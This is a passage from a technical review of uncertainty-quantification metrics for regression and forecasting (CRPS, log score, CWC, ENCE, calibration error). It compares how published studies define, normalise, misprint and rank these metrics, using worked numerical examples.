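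The higher-is-better version penalises coverage that is too high as much as coverage that is too low, and it is very lenient near the nominal level. With η = 30, a shortfall of five percentage points lowers the score by 7%, whereas the original with η = 50 multiplies the width by 13. Jensen and colleagues' results for a Texas wind farm show how much the difference between versions matters. Three methods built on the same type of recurrent neural network produced the 90% intervals. The last column is the original CWC with η = 50, computed from each method's coverage and width.

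| Method | Coverage | Normalised width | Their CWC (higher is better) | Original CWC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 89.4% | 0.713 | 0.286 | 1.68 |
| EnCQR, their method | 91.5% | 0.859 | 0.140 | 0.86 |
| EnbPI, an earlier conformal method | 90.1% | 0.974 | 0.025 | 0.97 |

Quantile regression ranks best of the three under the lenient formula and worst under the other. The lenient formula seems more sensible here, because a 0.6-point shortfall in coverage could easily be chance in a year of hourly data with clustered errors, and quantile regression's intervals are 17% narrower than the next best.

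But the lenient formula isn't proper either. In Pinson and Tastu's example from the section on coverage, the true intervals have a width of 0.966 and the random, uninformative ones a width of 0.9, and both have exactly 90% coverage. The higher-is-better CWC is 0.034 for the true intervals and 0.1 for the random ones, so the random ones score better.

The MAPIE page also leaves out the normalisation. It defines the width in the formula as the average distance between the bounds, in the units of the target. If the mean width is 6 °C, the term 1 − W is −5, and the penalty raises the score instead of lowering it. With η = 30, intervals with 90% coverage would score −5, while equally wide intervals with 70% coverage would score −1.5, which counts as better. The formula makes sense only if the user first divides the width by the range of the target.

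### Factors and signs

The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, so a paper that reports the average without doubling it gives half the CRPS. The difference is easy to miss because some authors include the factor of 2 in their definition of the pinball loss. For example, Dheur and Ben Taieb estimate the CRPS of networks that output quantiles "by averaging the quantile score at 64 equidistant quantile levels", and a reader has to know whether that quantile score includes the factor.

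The number of levels matters too. Forecasting benchmarks often use only the nine levels from 10% to 90%, and then divide by the mean absolute value of the outcomes so that they can average over series with different units. The correct temperature forecast, with its standard deviation of 2 °C, can then have any of these values:

| Calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact CRPS | 1.13 °C |
| Average pinball loss over all levels | 0.56 °C |
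| Twice the average pinball loss at nine levels | 1.23 °C |
| Average pinball loss at nine levels, not doubled | 0.62 °C |
| Twice the nine-level average, divided by a mean absolute temperature of 15 °C | 0.08 |
| The same with temperatures in kelvin | 0.004 |

The nine-level figure is 9% too high because it leaves out the tails, where pinball losses are small. That error is harmless when all the models compared use the same levels. The last two rows differ because kelvin and Celsius have different zero points, so dividing by the mean absolute value suits quantities with a natural zero, such as sales or electricity demand, but not temperatures.

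Some differences come from misprints. The survey by Wibbeke and colleagues correctly defines the CRPS as an integral that is never negative, with lower values better, but the Gaussian formula printed below the definition has its signs reversed. For an outcome of 24 °C, it gives −2.91 °C instead of 2.91 °C. Anyone who copied the formula and still treated lower values as better would rank the worst forecasts first. The survey's coverage formula is also wrong. It checks whether the predicted value lies inside the interval, which is nearly always true, instead of checking the observed value.

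The MAPIE page contains similar mistakes. Its interval score adds 2/α times the absolute distance between the outcome and an interval boundary, even when the outcome is inside the interval. It defines size-stratified coverage as the sum of the coverages in groups of similar interval width, so three groups with 90% coverage each would give 2.7. Its formula for the HSIC, which measures the dependence between width and coverage, lacks the usual division by roughly the square of the number of test points, so doubling the test set would quadruple the value. A reader who implements these formulas as printed will get wrong numbers, though the misprints don't show that anyone's code is wrong.

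The symbol α also has different meanings in different papers. In the interval score, which multiplies the size of each miss by 2/α, α is 0.1 for a 90% interval, but Dheur and Ben Taieb use α for the coverage level itself when they describe conformal prediction. Entering α = 0.9 in the interval score would multiply misses by 2.2 instead of 20. For a Gaussian outcome with a standard deviation of 1, the true 90% intervals would then have an expected score of 3.38 instead of 4.13, and intervals that contain only 10% of outcomes would have the best expected score.

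Rounding has a small effect of the same kind. Wibbeke and colleagues suggest two standard deviations on each side of the mean as an approximate 95% interval, although the exact multiple is 1.96. The rounded intervals are 2% wider and their true coverage is 95.45%. With 10,000 test points the standard error of coverage is 0.2 percentage points, about half the 0.45-point excess, so a perfect model would appear slightly underconfident.

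### The log score and its constants

The log score depends on the units of the target, and dividing the target by s lowers every log score by ln s. Many networks train better on scaled targets, so most authors scale them, but they don't all convert the results back. Dheur and Ben Taieb train on targets with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then convert the predictions back to the original scale.

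The Gaussian log score also contains a constant, ½ log(2π) or about 0.92. Researchers often drop it when they use the log score as a training loss, because it doesn't affect training. Wibbeke and colleagues give two more variants, a general formula that sums the log score over the test points and a Gaussian one that averages it. The next table shows the expected log score of the correct temperature forecast under these conventions, for a place where noon temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 °C and a range of 40 °C.

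| Convention | Log score |
|---|---|
| Mean over the test points, in °C | 2.11 |
| Mean, in °F | 2.70 |
| Mean, target divided by its standard deviation | 0.03 |
| Mean, target scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | −1.58 |
| Mean, in °C, constant dropped | 1.19 |
| Sum over 1,000 test points, in °C | 2,112 |

The scaling doesn't affect comparisons within one paper, but dropping the constant is harmless only if the author drops it for every model. An author could easily get this wrong by scoring a Gaussian network with a loss that omits the constant and a mixture network with a full density from a software library. The Gaussian network would then have an artificial advantage of 0.92, more than twice the 0.35 difference between the ideal and climatological forecasters in the simulation from the first section.

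### What the width is divided by

The 90% intervals of the temperature forecast are 6.58 °C wide. Papers divide this width by different quantities to remove the units, which gives very different results.

| Divisor | Normalised width |
|---|---|
| Range of the target over several years, 40 °C | 0.16 |
| Range of the target in one test month, 15 °C | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation of the training targets, 8 °C | 0.82 |
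| Median absolute error, 1.35 °C | 4.88 |

The range is the most common divisor, but papers often don't say which data they take it from. Schweizer et al. say they use the highest and lowest outcomes in the test set. Li et al., Jensen et al. and Wibbeke et al. refer only to the range of the target.

The range of a test set grows with the number of test points, since a larger sample contains more extreme values. For Gaussian outcomes, the expected range is about 5.0 standard deviations with 100 test points, 6.5 with 1,000 and 7.7 with 10,000. If a model predicts the overall distribution for every point, its correct 90% intervals are 3.29 standard deviations wide, so its normalised width (interval width divided by range) is about 0.66, 0.51 and 0.43 respectively. A paper with a larger test set will therefore report a smaller normalised width for the same model.

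Li and colleagues also report a root-mean-square width instead of the mean width. The two are equal when all intervals have the same width, but the root mean square gives extra weight to wide intervals, so it penalizes methods that adapt their widths. In the first section's example of noisy and quiet days, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on half the days and 0.25 on the rest. The true 90% intervals have a mean width of 2.06 and a root-mean-square width of 2.40, while constant-width intervals must be 2.56 wide to contain 90% of outcomes overall. The true intervals are therefore 20% narrower than the constant ones by mean width, but only 6% narrower by root-mean-square width.

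The choice between mean and root-mean-square width also affects CWC. Li and colleagues' replacement formula uses the mean width, but in their tests on a large Californian dataset, most of the reported CWC values equal six times the root-mean-square width in the same table (for example, a CWC of 1.3495 and a width of 0.2249).

### Test sets, repeats and tuning

Papers that use the same formula still differ in how they test their models. Neural regression papers commonly use small public datasets from the UCI machine learning repository, which have no standard split into training and test data. Kuleshov and colleagues test on a random 25% of each dataset. Dheur and Ben Taieb use 10% for testing, 65% for training, 10% for tuning and 15% for recalibration. The next table shows the smallest test set in each of five studies and how uncertain a 90% coverage figure measured on it would be, assuming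 independent test points.

| Study | Smallest test set | Standard error of 90% coverage, in percentage points | What the study averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and colleagues | about 48 points | 4.3 | 5 random splits |
| Dheur and Ben Taieb | about 14 points | 8.0 | 5 random splits |
| Li and colleagues | 288 points (2 days) | 1.8 | 20 training runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | about 4,400 points (6 months) | 0.5 | 10 training runs |
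| Schweizer and colleagues | about 73 points (6 years of monthly data) | 3.5 | 18 to 27 series per dataset |

On test sets of a few dozen points, chance can account for much of a reported calibration error. Kuleshov and colleagues use a sum of squared errors over levels from 10% to 90%. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected error of 1.65/n on this metric, where n is the number of test points. That is 0.034 for their smallest dataset and 0.0008 for their largest. Their reported errors after recalibration range from 0.006 to 0.083, so some of the variation between datasets is probably due to test set size rather than to how well recalibration worked.

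The meaning of a "±" depends on the last column of the table. Retraining a model on the same data and testing it on the same test set shows how much the result depends on random initial weights and similar choices. A new random split also changes the test points, so it reveals some of the sampling error too. With random forests on one Portuguese electricity series, Jensen and colleagues report a coverage of 90.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points over ten runs. That standard deviation measures only the randomness in training, and coverage on another test year could differ by much more.

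Authors also differ in whether they average coverage and width over runs before computing CWC, or compute CWC for each run and then average. Jensen and colleagues report quantile regression on another of these series with a mean coverage of 80.0%, a standard deviation of 12.5 points, a width of 0.184 and a CWC of 0.604. Their formula gives this CWC for the mean coverage and mean width. If half of the runs had a coverage of 67.5% and half 92.5%, the average of the runs' CWC values would be 0.49. Li and colleagues seem to average the runs' CWC values instead. Their network had a mean coverage of 92.4% on the winter data, above the nominal 90%, and a width of 0.020. The formula gives a CWC of about 0.12 for these averages, but they report 0.41, presumably because some runs fell below 90% and incurred the penalty.

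The forecast horizon affects scores as much as the model does. Jensen and colleagues forecast 24 hours ahead for most series, and Schweizer and colleagues one step ahead. El Halabi and Brandt simulated forecast errors with the same variance but different persistence. When the errors changed very slowly, the best one-step-ahead 90% intervals had an interval score of about 2.3, against 4.15 when the errors were independent. Those intervals covered only 83% to 86% of outcomes, which explains part of the gain. Scores from papers that forecast the same series at different horizons are not comparable.

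Tuning can favour one method within a comparison. Li and colleagues chose their own network's settings by trial and error but took the competing models' settings from earlier papers. In the tests on Californian data, they also set the nominal level of two statistical competitors to 92%, although they computed CWC for all methods with a 90% target. For a Gaussian forecast, 92% intervals are 6% wider than 90% intervals, which raises the competitors' CWC by 6%. The extra width also makes them less likely to incur the steep penalty for low coverage, so the net effect is unclear. Their network's intervals were less than half as wide as the competitors' in every season, a difference too large for the nominal level to explain.

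A tuning rule can also set the balance between calibration and accuracy. Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the strength of each calibration penalty by minimising calibration error on the validation data, while allowing the CRPS to rise by up to 10%. They took this idea from a paper on classifiers that allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1%. With the stricter limit, the same method would probably have had a better CRPS and a worse calibration error. El Halabi and Brandt report the score at approximately the best step size for each simulated setting. For independent errors, the smallest step size gave a score of 4.15 and the largest gave 4.43, so a user who had to guess the step size could get a score up to 7% worse than the one reported.

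Papers must also choose how to summarize results across datasets. Scores in different units can't be averaged, so Dheur and Ben Taieb report Cohen's d, the difference between two methods' mean scores divided by the standard deviation over the five splits. They treat a d of −0.8 as large and −2 as huge. But a huge d doesn't mean a useful improvement. If the CRPS falls from 0.500 to 0.495 and the standard deviation is 0.002, d is −2.5. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the same improvement gives a d of −0.1. Large test sets reduce the variation between splits, so they tend to produce larger effect sizes for the same gain.

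### Data for recalibration

Recalibration needs data, and the source of that data differs across papers. Kuleshov and colleagues reused the training set, Dheur and Ben Taieb held out 15% of each dataset, and Schweizer and colleagues used their validation set as the first calibration window, then updated that window after every outcome. The choice affects the baseline model even before recalibration, because held-out data can't be used to train it.

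Authors don't agree on what counts as recalibration. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Exact Stiefel Optimization for Probabilistic PLS*, present a method that predicts one set of biological measurements from another and gives each prediction a Gaussian distribution. They report near-nominal coverage "without post-hoc recalibration", but the last stage of their method rescales the predicted covariance by an empirical calibration factor. This resembles the recalibration by Levi and colleagues, who multiply all standard deviations by one number. For the overconfident forecaster from the section on scoring rules, doubling the standard deviations would raise the coverage of 90% intervals from 59% to 90%. Hu and Wang's coverage therefore applies to the method with its rescaling, and shouldn't be compared with the coverage of a competitor that had no such step.

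### Coverage and width in 2026

Recent papers report intervals in different ways. Two 2026 papers, one by Schweizer and colleagues and the other by El Halabi and Brandt, study conformal intervals for time series at a nominal level of 90%. The first reports coverage, width divided by the range of the test set, and a modified interval score. The second reports the ordinary interval score without normalisation, because all of its simulated errors have known variances.

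Papers also differ in how they decide whether coverage is acceptable. Schweizer and colleagues set their threshold, described in the section on coverage, at 84.2% for the series with about 73 test points and 88.3% for hourly wind data with about 878. They flag a combination of model and score if at least a quarter of a dataset's series fall below the threshold. If the coverage were correct, about 5% would fall below it by chance. El Halabi and Brandt count any coverage below 89% as a failure.

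Suppose a method covers 88.5% of 400 test points. The first rule, whose threshold is 87.5% at this size, accepts the method, while the second rule's fixed threshold rejects it. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so 88.5% is compatible with a true coverage of 90%. The fixed threshold is reasonable for El Halabi and Brandt, who average long simulations over ten random seeds, but it would reject many sound methods on real datasets of this size.

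El Halabi and Brandt apply the same 89% threshold to a rolling window of 100 observations to measure how quickly a method recovers after the data change abruptly. They count the steps from when the rolling coverage first drops below 89% until it returns. But a method with a true coverage of 90% will fall below 89% in about 30% of these windows. The measure would usually record a dip at some point in an 800-step segment even if the data had not changed, so short recovery times are hard to distinguish from chance dips.

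## When metrics disagree about which model is better

Researchers who use the same formulas, units and test set avoid the discrepancies described in the previous section, but they can still reach opposite conclusions about which model is better if they use different metrics. Several studies have examined how this happens. Three of them recommend a metric, but they disagree on which one.

### One network, four training losses

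Chung and colleagues trained the same small network four times to predict a mean and a standard deviation, each time minimising a different proper score. They generated the data themselves, so they could also score the true distribution. They split the input range into four equal stretches, with noise standard deviations of 1, 0.01, 1.5 and 0.5. The table gives the results on 100 test points after training on 200. Lower is better in every column.

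| Training loss | RMSE | Calibration error | Log score | CRPS | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.689 | 0.057 | 2.214 | 0.604 | 2.990 |
| CRPS | 0.864 | 0.056 | 1.266 | 0.427 | 2.323 |
| Pinball loss | 0.880 | 0.092 | 4.264 | 0.434 | 2.434 |
| Interval score | 0.916 | 0.066 | 0.780 | 0.447 | 2.309 |
| (True distribution) | 0.824 | 0.013 | −0.083 | 0.370 | 1.758 |

The network trained with the CRPS has the best CRPS, as expected. But the network trained with the interval score has the best log score, and the network trained with the log score ranks only third on it. In one stretch of the data, the log-score network's means were far off, and it had learned large standard deviations to compensate. A network can get stuck in this state because training with the log score adjusts the mean in proportion to the error divided by the predicted variance, so the mean hardly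 moves where the variance is large.

The paper's pinball column (left out above) ranks the four networks in the same order as the CRPS, as it must, because the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss. The paper is therefore not quite right to conclude that each proper score ranks the networks differently. Its results contain three rankings, and the log score's differs most from the other two.

The stretch with almost no noise probably explains the disagreement. Suppose a network's typical error there is 0.1 and its predicted standard deviation is 0.02, while the true noise is 0.01. Only a quarter of the test points are affected, but this raises the overall mean log score by about 3.2 and the mean CRPS by 0.016. The log score therefore depends heavily on how a network does in the low-noise stretch, while the CRPS depends heavily on the noisy ones.

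Random variation between training runs can also affect which model scores better. When Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the networks trained with the CRPS also had the best average interval score, at 2.69 against 2.88 for the networks trained with the interval score itself. The standard errors were 0.19 and 0.35, so these runs don't establish which of the two is better.

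In the repeats, the networks trained with the log score had the lowest calibration error, 0.029, which is about what a perfect model averages on 100 test points. But they had twice the RMSE of the networks trained with the CRPS (2.05 against 1.02) and a much worse CRPS (0.77 against 0.49). Someone who selected a model by calibration error alone would have picked the least accurate of the four.

### Thirteen metrics on 26 datasets

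Wibbeke and colleagues made a much broader comparison, released as a preprint in August 2025 and published in revised form in a journal in 2026. They computed 13 metrics on 16 real datasets of 164 to 34,941 rows and on 10 noise-free synthetic datasets of 1,000 rows each. For each dataset, they trained one ensemble of five networks with the log score and held out 30% of the rows for testing.

They then ranked the datasets from best to worst under each metric. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They reasoned that a well-calibrated model should rank well under every metric.

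On the real data, most metrics fell into two clusters. One contained the RMSE, sharpness, log score, CRPS, interval score and pinball loss. The other contained Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration error, two measures of interval coverage (the ECPE and QCE) and, more loosely, the ENCE. Coverage at the 95% level, CWC and the UCE fell outside both. Some correlations between the clusters were moderately negative, so a dataset on which the model did very well by CRPS could be among its worst by calibration error.

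Wibbeke and colleagues attribute the cluster around the CRPS to the theory that proper scoring rules share, but the cluster includes sharpness, which isn't a scoring rule and doesn't depend on the outcomes. The six metrics do all rise with the scale and noise of the target.

The paper says that the input features were scaled between 0 and 1, but doesn't mention the targets. If the targets kept their original units, the rankings in this cluster partly reflect those units. For example, one dataset records the output of a power plant. Converting that output from megawatts to kilowatts would multiply the dataset's RMSE, sharpness, CRPS, interval score and pinball loss by 1,000 and add 6.9 to its log score, which would probably make it the worst dataset on all six metrics. Its calibration error and ENCE would not change.

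Standardising the targets would only partly solve this. Suppose two models are both perfect, and the noise is 0.1 on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, in units of the target's standard deviation. The CRPS is nine times as high on the noisier dataset, while both calibration errors are zero apart from chance, so their order is random. We should therefore expect a weak correlation between the two clusters if the metrics work properly and measure different things. To find out which metric leads to the better model, an evaluator has to compare several models on the same dataset, but this part of the benchmark had only one model per dataset.

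The synthetic datasets gave similar clusters, and the negative correlations mostly disappeared, except that the ENCE now correlated negatively with most of the other metrics. This raises some doubt about the paper's later recommendation of the ENCE, but it isn't strong evidence against the metric, given the argument about noise and units.

### Why proper scores barely react to recalibration

Wibbeke and colleagues next recalibrated the model for each of the benchmark's 16 real datasets with four methods: isotonic regression, scaling all variances by one factor, GP-Normal, and GP-Beta. The last two use Gaussian processes to adjust the predicted distributions. They counted a metric as improved or worsened only if it changed by more than 3%.

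This comparison keeps the dataset fixed, so differences in units can't explain the result. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved and another got worse. The proper scores often counted as unchanged under the 3% rule, while the calibration errors moved a lot, in both directions. The paper concludes that proper scores are less sensitive to recalibration.

The difference is real, but the 3% rule exaggerates it. The next table shows the expected value of each metric on a very large test set when the outcome is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast is correct except that its standard deviation is 10% too small. W is the normalised width of the correct 95% intervals.

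| Metric | Correct forecast | Standard deviation 10% too small | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.566 | +0.3% |
| Log score | 1.419 | 1.431 | +0.8% |
| Interval score, 95% | 4.68 | 4.78 | +2.2% |
| CWC, 95%, η = 50 | W | 4.5 W | +350% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.017 | from zero |
| ENCE | 0 | 0.11 | from zero |

All three proper scores get worse, but each by less than the 3% threshold. Most of the CRPS comes from noise that no model can remove, so a small error in the predicted spread changes it by only a small percentage. The ideal ENCE is zero, so almost any error in the spread causes a large relative change.

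If an evaluator scores both forecasts on the same outcomes, much of the noise cancels, and about 900 test points are enough to detect the 0.3% difference at twice its standard error. Whether 0.3% matters depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who only needs a good overall distribution can ignore it, but the 95% intervals now contain 92% of outcomes, which matters to anyone who relies on them.

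### A test with known answers

Wibbeke and colleagues also built a test with artificial predictions, so that they knew the true uncertainty. They kept the outcomes y of each real dataset, assigned each point a standard deviation σ, and drew the prediction ŷ from a Gaussian centred on y with that standard deviation. The errors then have exactly the stated spread, and the authors call these predictions perfectly calibrated. They spoiled the predictions in four ways and recorded which metrics got worse by at least 3%:

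- They multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9.
- They multiplied the standard deviations by factors that ran from 0.9 to 1.1 across the points.
- They multiplied every prediction by 0.9.
- They multiplied the predictions by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9.

When only the standard deviations shrank, the calibration errors nearly always detected the change and the proper scores generally didn't, as the table above suggests. More surprisingly, when every prediction shrank by 10%, the log score got worse but the CRPS, interval score and pinball loss often improved, which the authors count as a mistake by the latter three metrics.

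On some datasets it was probably no mistake, because the shrunken predictions can really be better. Write the prediction as ŷ = y + σε, where ε is a standard Gaussian draw. Multiplying it by c gives the error

y − cŷ = (1 − c)y − cσε,

and since ε is independent of y, the mean squared error is

(1 − c)² E[y²] + c² E[σ²].

At c = 1 the expected squared error is E[σ²]. At c = 0.9 it is 0.01 E[y²] + 0.81 E[σ²], which is smaller when E[y²] is less than 19 E[σ²]. Shrinking all predictions by 10% therefore reduces the squared error if the typical σ is more than about 23% of the typical size of the target.

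The reason is regression to the mean. Many very high predictions are high because their random error happened to be positive, so their outcomes tend to be lower than predicted. The artificial predictions don't make the correction that an ideal forecaster would make given ŷ and σ, so they are average-calibrated but not auto-calibrated.

Suppose the outcomes are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.5 everywhere.

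| Forecast | CRPS | Log score | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial prediction: mean ŷ, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.282 | 0.726 | 0 |
| Mean 0.9ŷ, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.261 | 0.651 | 0.08 |
| Ideal: mean 0.8ŷ, standard deviation 0.447 | 0.252 | 0.614 | 0 |

The "spoiled" forecast in the middle row is closer to the ideal one, and both proper scores reflect that. The ENCE rises from 0 to 0.08 because the errors are now smaller than the stated 0.5. The benchmark would count a correct detection for the ENCE but not for the CRPS.

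Whether the condition holds depends on the dataset. The benchmark's formulas make the typical σ at least about 7% of the target's range. For a target spread evenly between zero and its maximum, the condition requires a typical σ of about 13% of the range. For a target that clusters near zero, with a typical size of a fifth of the range, it requires less than 5%, so shrinking helps. The formulas also add a term between 0 and 1 to every σ, regardless of the target's units. That term is large relative to a target between 0 and 1 but negligible for one that runs into the thousands.

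In the example the log score improves too, whereas in the benchmark it got worse. A possible explanation is that the formulas add a random term to σ whose standard deviation equals the constant part, 5% of the range. For a target with a large range, the sum is negative at up to 16% of points, and the benchmark replaces those values with a tiny constant. The prediction at such a point is almost exactly right, but after shrinking by 10% it lies a huge number of standard deviations from the outcome. The log score grows with the square of that number, so a few of these points can outweigh all the others. The ENCE would also change sharply, because it divides by the predicted spread.

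### The case for ENCE and CWC

Wibbeke and colleagues consider the last of the four alterations the most realistic, and they ran it 100 times. CWC, the ENCE and the UCE detected the damage most reliably, with CWC the most stable, and the log score was the only proper score that did well. Detection was worst on the two smallest datasets, with 164 and 206 rows. Wibbeke and colleagues advise using at least 500 to 1,000 samples. Overall, they recommend the ENCE, with CWC close behind.

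The test supports only the narrower claim that these metrics change a lot when someone disturbs the predictions. It included no harmless changes or improvements, so a metric that got worse after every change would have scored perfectly.

CWC's success also comes partly from its steep penalty. With η = 50, a drop in coverage from 95% to 92% multiplies the score by 5, or by 4.5 after accounting for the narrower width, so the change easily passes a 3% threshold. The steep penalty makes CWC sensitive to chance shortfalls in coverage, and CWC is still an improper score.

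The paper praises the ENCE for needing no hyperparameters, but someone still has to choose the number of bins. The main analysis used 10, and repeating it with 7 and 15 did not substantially change how the metrics behaved. This suggests that the ENCE's ability to detect miscalibration doesn't depend heavily on the number of bins, but ENCE values from papers with different binning still aren't comparable.

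The larger problem is that ENCE isn't designed to compare models of different accuracy, and the benchmark did not include an uninformative model that predicts the same distribution for every input.

### The case for calibration error

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead judged Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration error the most stable and easiest to interpret of the four metrics they compared in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*. The other three were the log score, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and absolute error, and the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). The AUSE uses the confidence curve that Pernot prefers, but with the mean absolute error instead of the RMSE. It is the area between this curve and the one obtained by removing the points with the largest actual errors first, so lower is better.

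They trained two kinds of model on four synthetic datasets. One was an ensemble that outputs a Gaussian, and the other was an energy-based model, which can represent a distribution of any shape. Two of the datasets are deliberately difficult. In one, the outcomes follow two separate branches, and in the other, the test data covers a gap in the training data.

| Dataset | Model | Calibration error | Log score | AUSE |
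|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches | Ensemble | 0.0229 | 0.81 | 0.007 |
| Two branches | Energy-based | 0.0018 | −0.65 | 0.582 |
| Two branches | True distribution | 0.0001 | −0.79 | 0.518 |
| Gap in training data | Ensemble | 0.0145 | 36.4 | 0.602 |
| Gap in training data | Energy-based | 0.0298 | 31.2 | 1.389 |
| Gap in training data | True distribution | 0.0001 | −1.59 | 0.545 |

On the two-branch data, the ensemble predicted a wide Gaussian centered midway between the branches, where outcomes almost never occur. Its AUSE is nearly perfect and far better than that of the true distribution. The distance from the midpoint to either branch depends only on the input, so the ensemble can predict the size of its error very accurately. The AUSE is useful for deciding which predictions to discard, but it can rank a badly wrong distribution above the right one.

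Calibration error does better there, but not on the data with a gap. About 30% of the test inputs fall in the gap, where both models were badly wrong. Calibration error counts a miss by 60 standard deviations the same as a miss by 5. A model that misses every outcome in the gap on the same side and is perfectly calibrated elsewhere has an average squared distance of 0.03 between its curve and the diagonal, however large the misses are. The energy-based model's value is 0.0298. The ensemble even has a lower calibration error on this dataset than on the two-branch one, although its log score is much worse here (36.4 against 0.81).

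The paper's experiment with real images is a clearer warning against judging a model by calibration error alone. A network estimated how far each pixel shifts between the left and right images of a stereo camera, and the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the images. The average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels and the log score more than doubled, but calibration error improved from 0.266 to 0.169. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network's training loss copes well with noise. A simpler explanation is that the network was underconfident at the start, and its errors grew until they came closer to matching its stated uncertainty. The paper does note that the loss tends to produce predictions that aren't sharp.

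Calibration error fluctuated least when Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues computed each metric on test sets of 8 to 65,536 points. But it is built from squared gaps, which are tiny for any reasonable model, so its curve will look flat beside the log score's. On the dataset whose noise varies with the input, calibration error was 0.0001 for the ensemble, the energy-based model and the true distribution. Their log scores were −0.109, −0.099 and −0.147 respectively, which at least distinguished both models from the true distribution.

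### The case for plotting errors against uncertainty

The third recommendation, from chemistry, is to use the plot of RMSE against predicted spread that underlies the ENCE. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) compared the plot with the miscalibration area, the log score and the rank correlation, and concluded that the plot is superior. Their evidence is better than a simulation in one respect, because the failures occurred by accident in ordinary models.

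They used nine random forests that predict logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between oil and water, trained on 100 to 150,000 molecules and tested on 5,000. Seven of the nine had a miscalibration area of 0.01 or less. In the plots, the points for these seven should lie on a line with a slope of 1, but the fitted slopes were between 0.55 and 0.69. The forests were overconfident where they stated low uncertainty and underconfident where they stated high uncertainty, and the two errors cancelled in the overall calibration curve, as in the example of the forecaster on noisy and quiet days.

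The most controlled comparison in the paper uses one neural network with two sets of uncertainties. Both sets are based on a molecule's distance from similar training molecules inside the network, but the researchers measured that distance at a different layer for each set. Since the predictions are identical, accuracy can't affect which set scores better.

| Uncertainty based on | Log score | Rank correlation (higher is better) | Miscalibration area | Slope (ideal 1) |
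|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| Earlier layer | −0.46 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 1.85 |

The last layer scores better on three of the metrics, and the earlier layer scores better on rank correlation. The disagreement is reasonable because rank correlation depends only on the order of the uncertainties. The earlier layer ordered the molecules better but gave them the wrong uncertainty values. When the researchers refitted the formula that turns distances into variances, the earlier layer's log score improved to −0.48 and its rank correlation stayed at 0.23.

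Rasmussen and colleagues also point out that it is unclear what counts as a good rank correlation. They cite one paper that took values between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence of useful uncertainties, and another that treated 0.52 as disappointing. To estimate the value that perfect uncertainties would give, they draw random errors from the model's own predicted uncertainties, compute the metric, and repeat this about 1,000 times. For the forest trained on 150,000 molecules, this value was only 0.21, and the observed value was 0.14. The simulation assumes Gaussian errors, so it can mislead when the errors have heavy tails.

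The slope of a line fitted to the plot can look good even when the points don't follow the line. For a network trained on 10,000 molecules, the slope was 1.12, but the line explained only 31% of the variation between bins. Like the ENCE, the plot doesn't reward accuracy.

### Accurate models and calibrated models

Accuracy matters most when the candidates differ in it, as they did in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, the study of optical pulse signals such as those a smartwatch records. It compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty, seven of them for predicting blood pressure, using two network designs, AlexNet and the larger ResNet. The next table shows four combinations of method and network for systolic pressure, tested on 51,720 recordings from patients who also appear in the training data.

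| Network and method | Mean absolute error (mmHg) | CRPS (mmHg) | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Monte Carlo dropout | 8.38 | 5.99 | 0.062 |
| ResNet, ensemble | 8.64 | 6.18 | 0.103 |
| AlexNet, ensemble | 10.25 | 7.27 | 0.025 |
| AlexNet, quantile regression with isotonic recalibration | 10.49 | 7.44 | 0.016 |

Monte Carlo dropout combines many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. The CRPS ranks these four in the opposite order to the ENCE, except for the two ResNet methods. The researchers selected the most reliable models by ENCE, averaged over systolic and diastolic pressure, so the AlexNet model in the last row came first. Its typical error is 25% larger than that of the ResNet with dropout.

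CRPS puts the two faults on a common scale. An ENCE of 0.062 means that the predicted standard deviations are off by around 6%, which raises the CRPS of a Gaussian forecast by about 0.1%. The AlexNet model's CRPS is 24% higher than the ResNet's. A hospital could also correct most of that 6% error by recalibrating, but no recalibration would make AlexNet's predictions as accurate as the ResNet's. For nearly any use, the ResNet with dropout is the better choice here, and ENCE is the wrong metric for choosing between the two.

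On a harder test with 144 patients who were not in the training data, every combination had a systolic CRPS between 8.71 and 9.12. With accuracy so similar, the metrics largely agreed, and the ResNet ensemble had the best CRPS and ENCE. Recalibration often made results worse in this test. Scaling the variances of the AlexNet ensemble raised its ENCE from 0.045 to 0.095, and one set of nominal 68% conformal intervals covered only 59% of outcomes. The researchers suspect that the 45 patients in the calibration set differed too much from those in the test set.

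Overall, the study found that the best method depends on the metric, on how a model expresses its uncertainty, and on whether one looks at all patients together or at smaller groups. The same text appears in QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), the official report of the European project behind the study. Similarly, *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* found that no method did well on all four metrics. Networks that predict their own variance had a good ENCE but were poor at recognising unfamiliar molecules, while methods based on the density of the training data were relatively good at that.

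### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

Wibbeke and colleagues warn that someone could make almost any recalibration method look successful by choosing which metric to report, because at least one metric nearly always improved in their experiments.

The more metrics a paper reports, the more likely a new method is to win on at least one by chance. Suppose the new method is exactly as good as the old one, and either is equally likely to win on each metric. With one metric, the new method wins half the time. With three independent metrics, it wins on at least one 88% of the time, and with five, 97% of the time. The 13 metrics in the benchmark are far from independent, but they form two clusters plus three metrics outside them, which could easily amount to five independent metrics.

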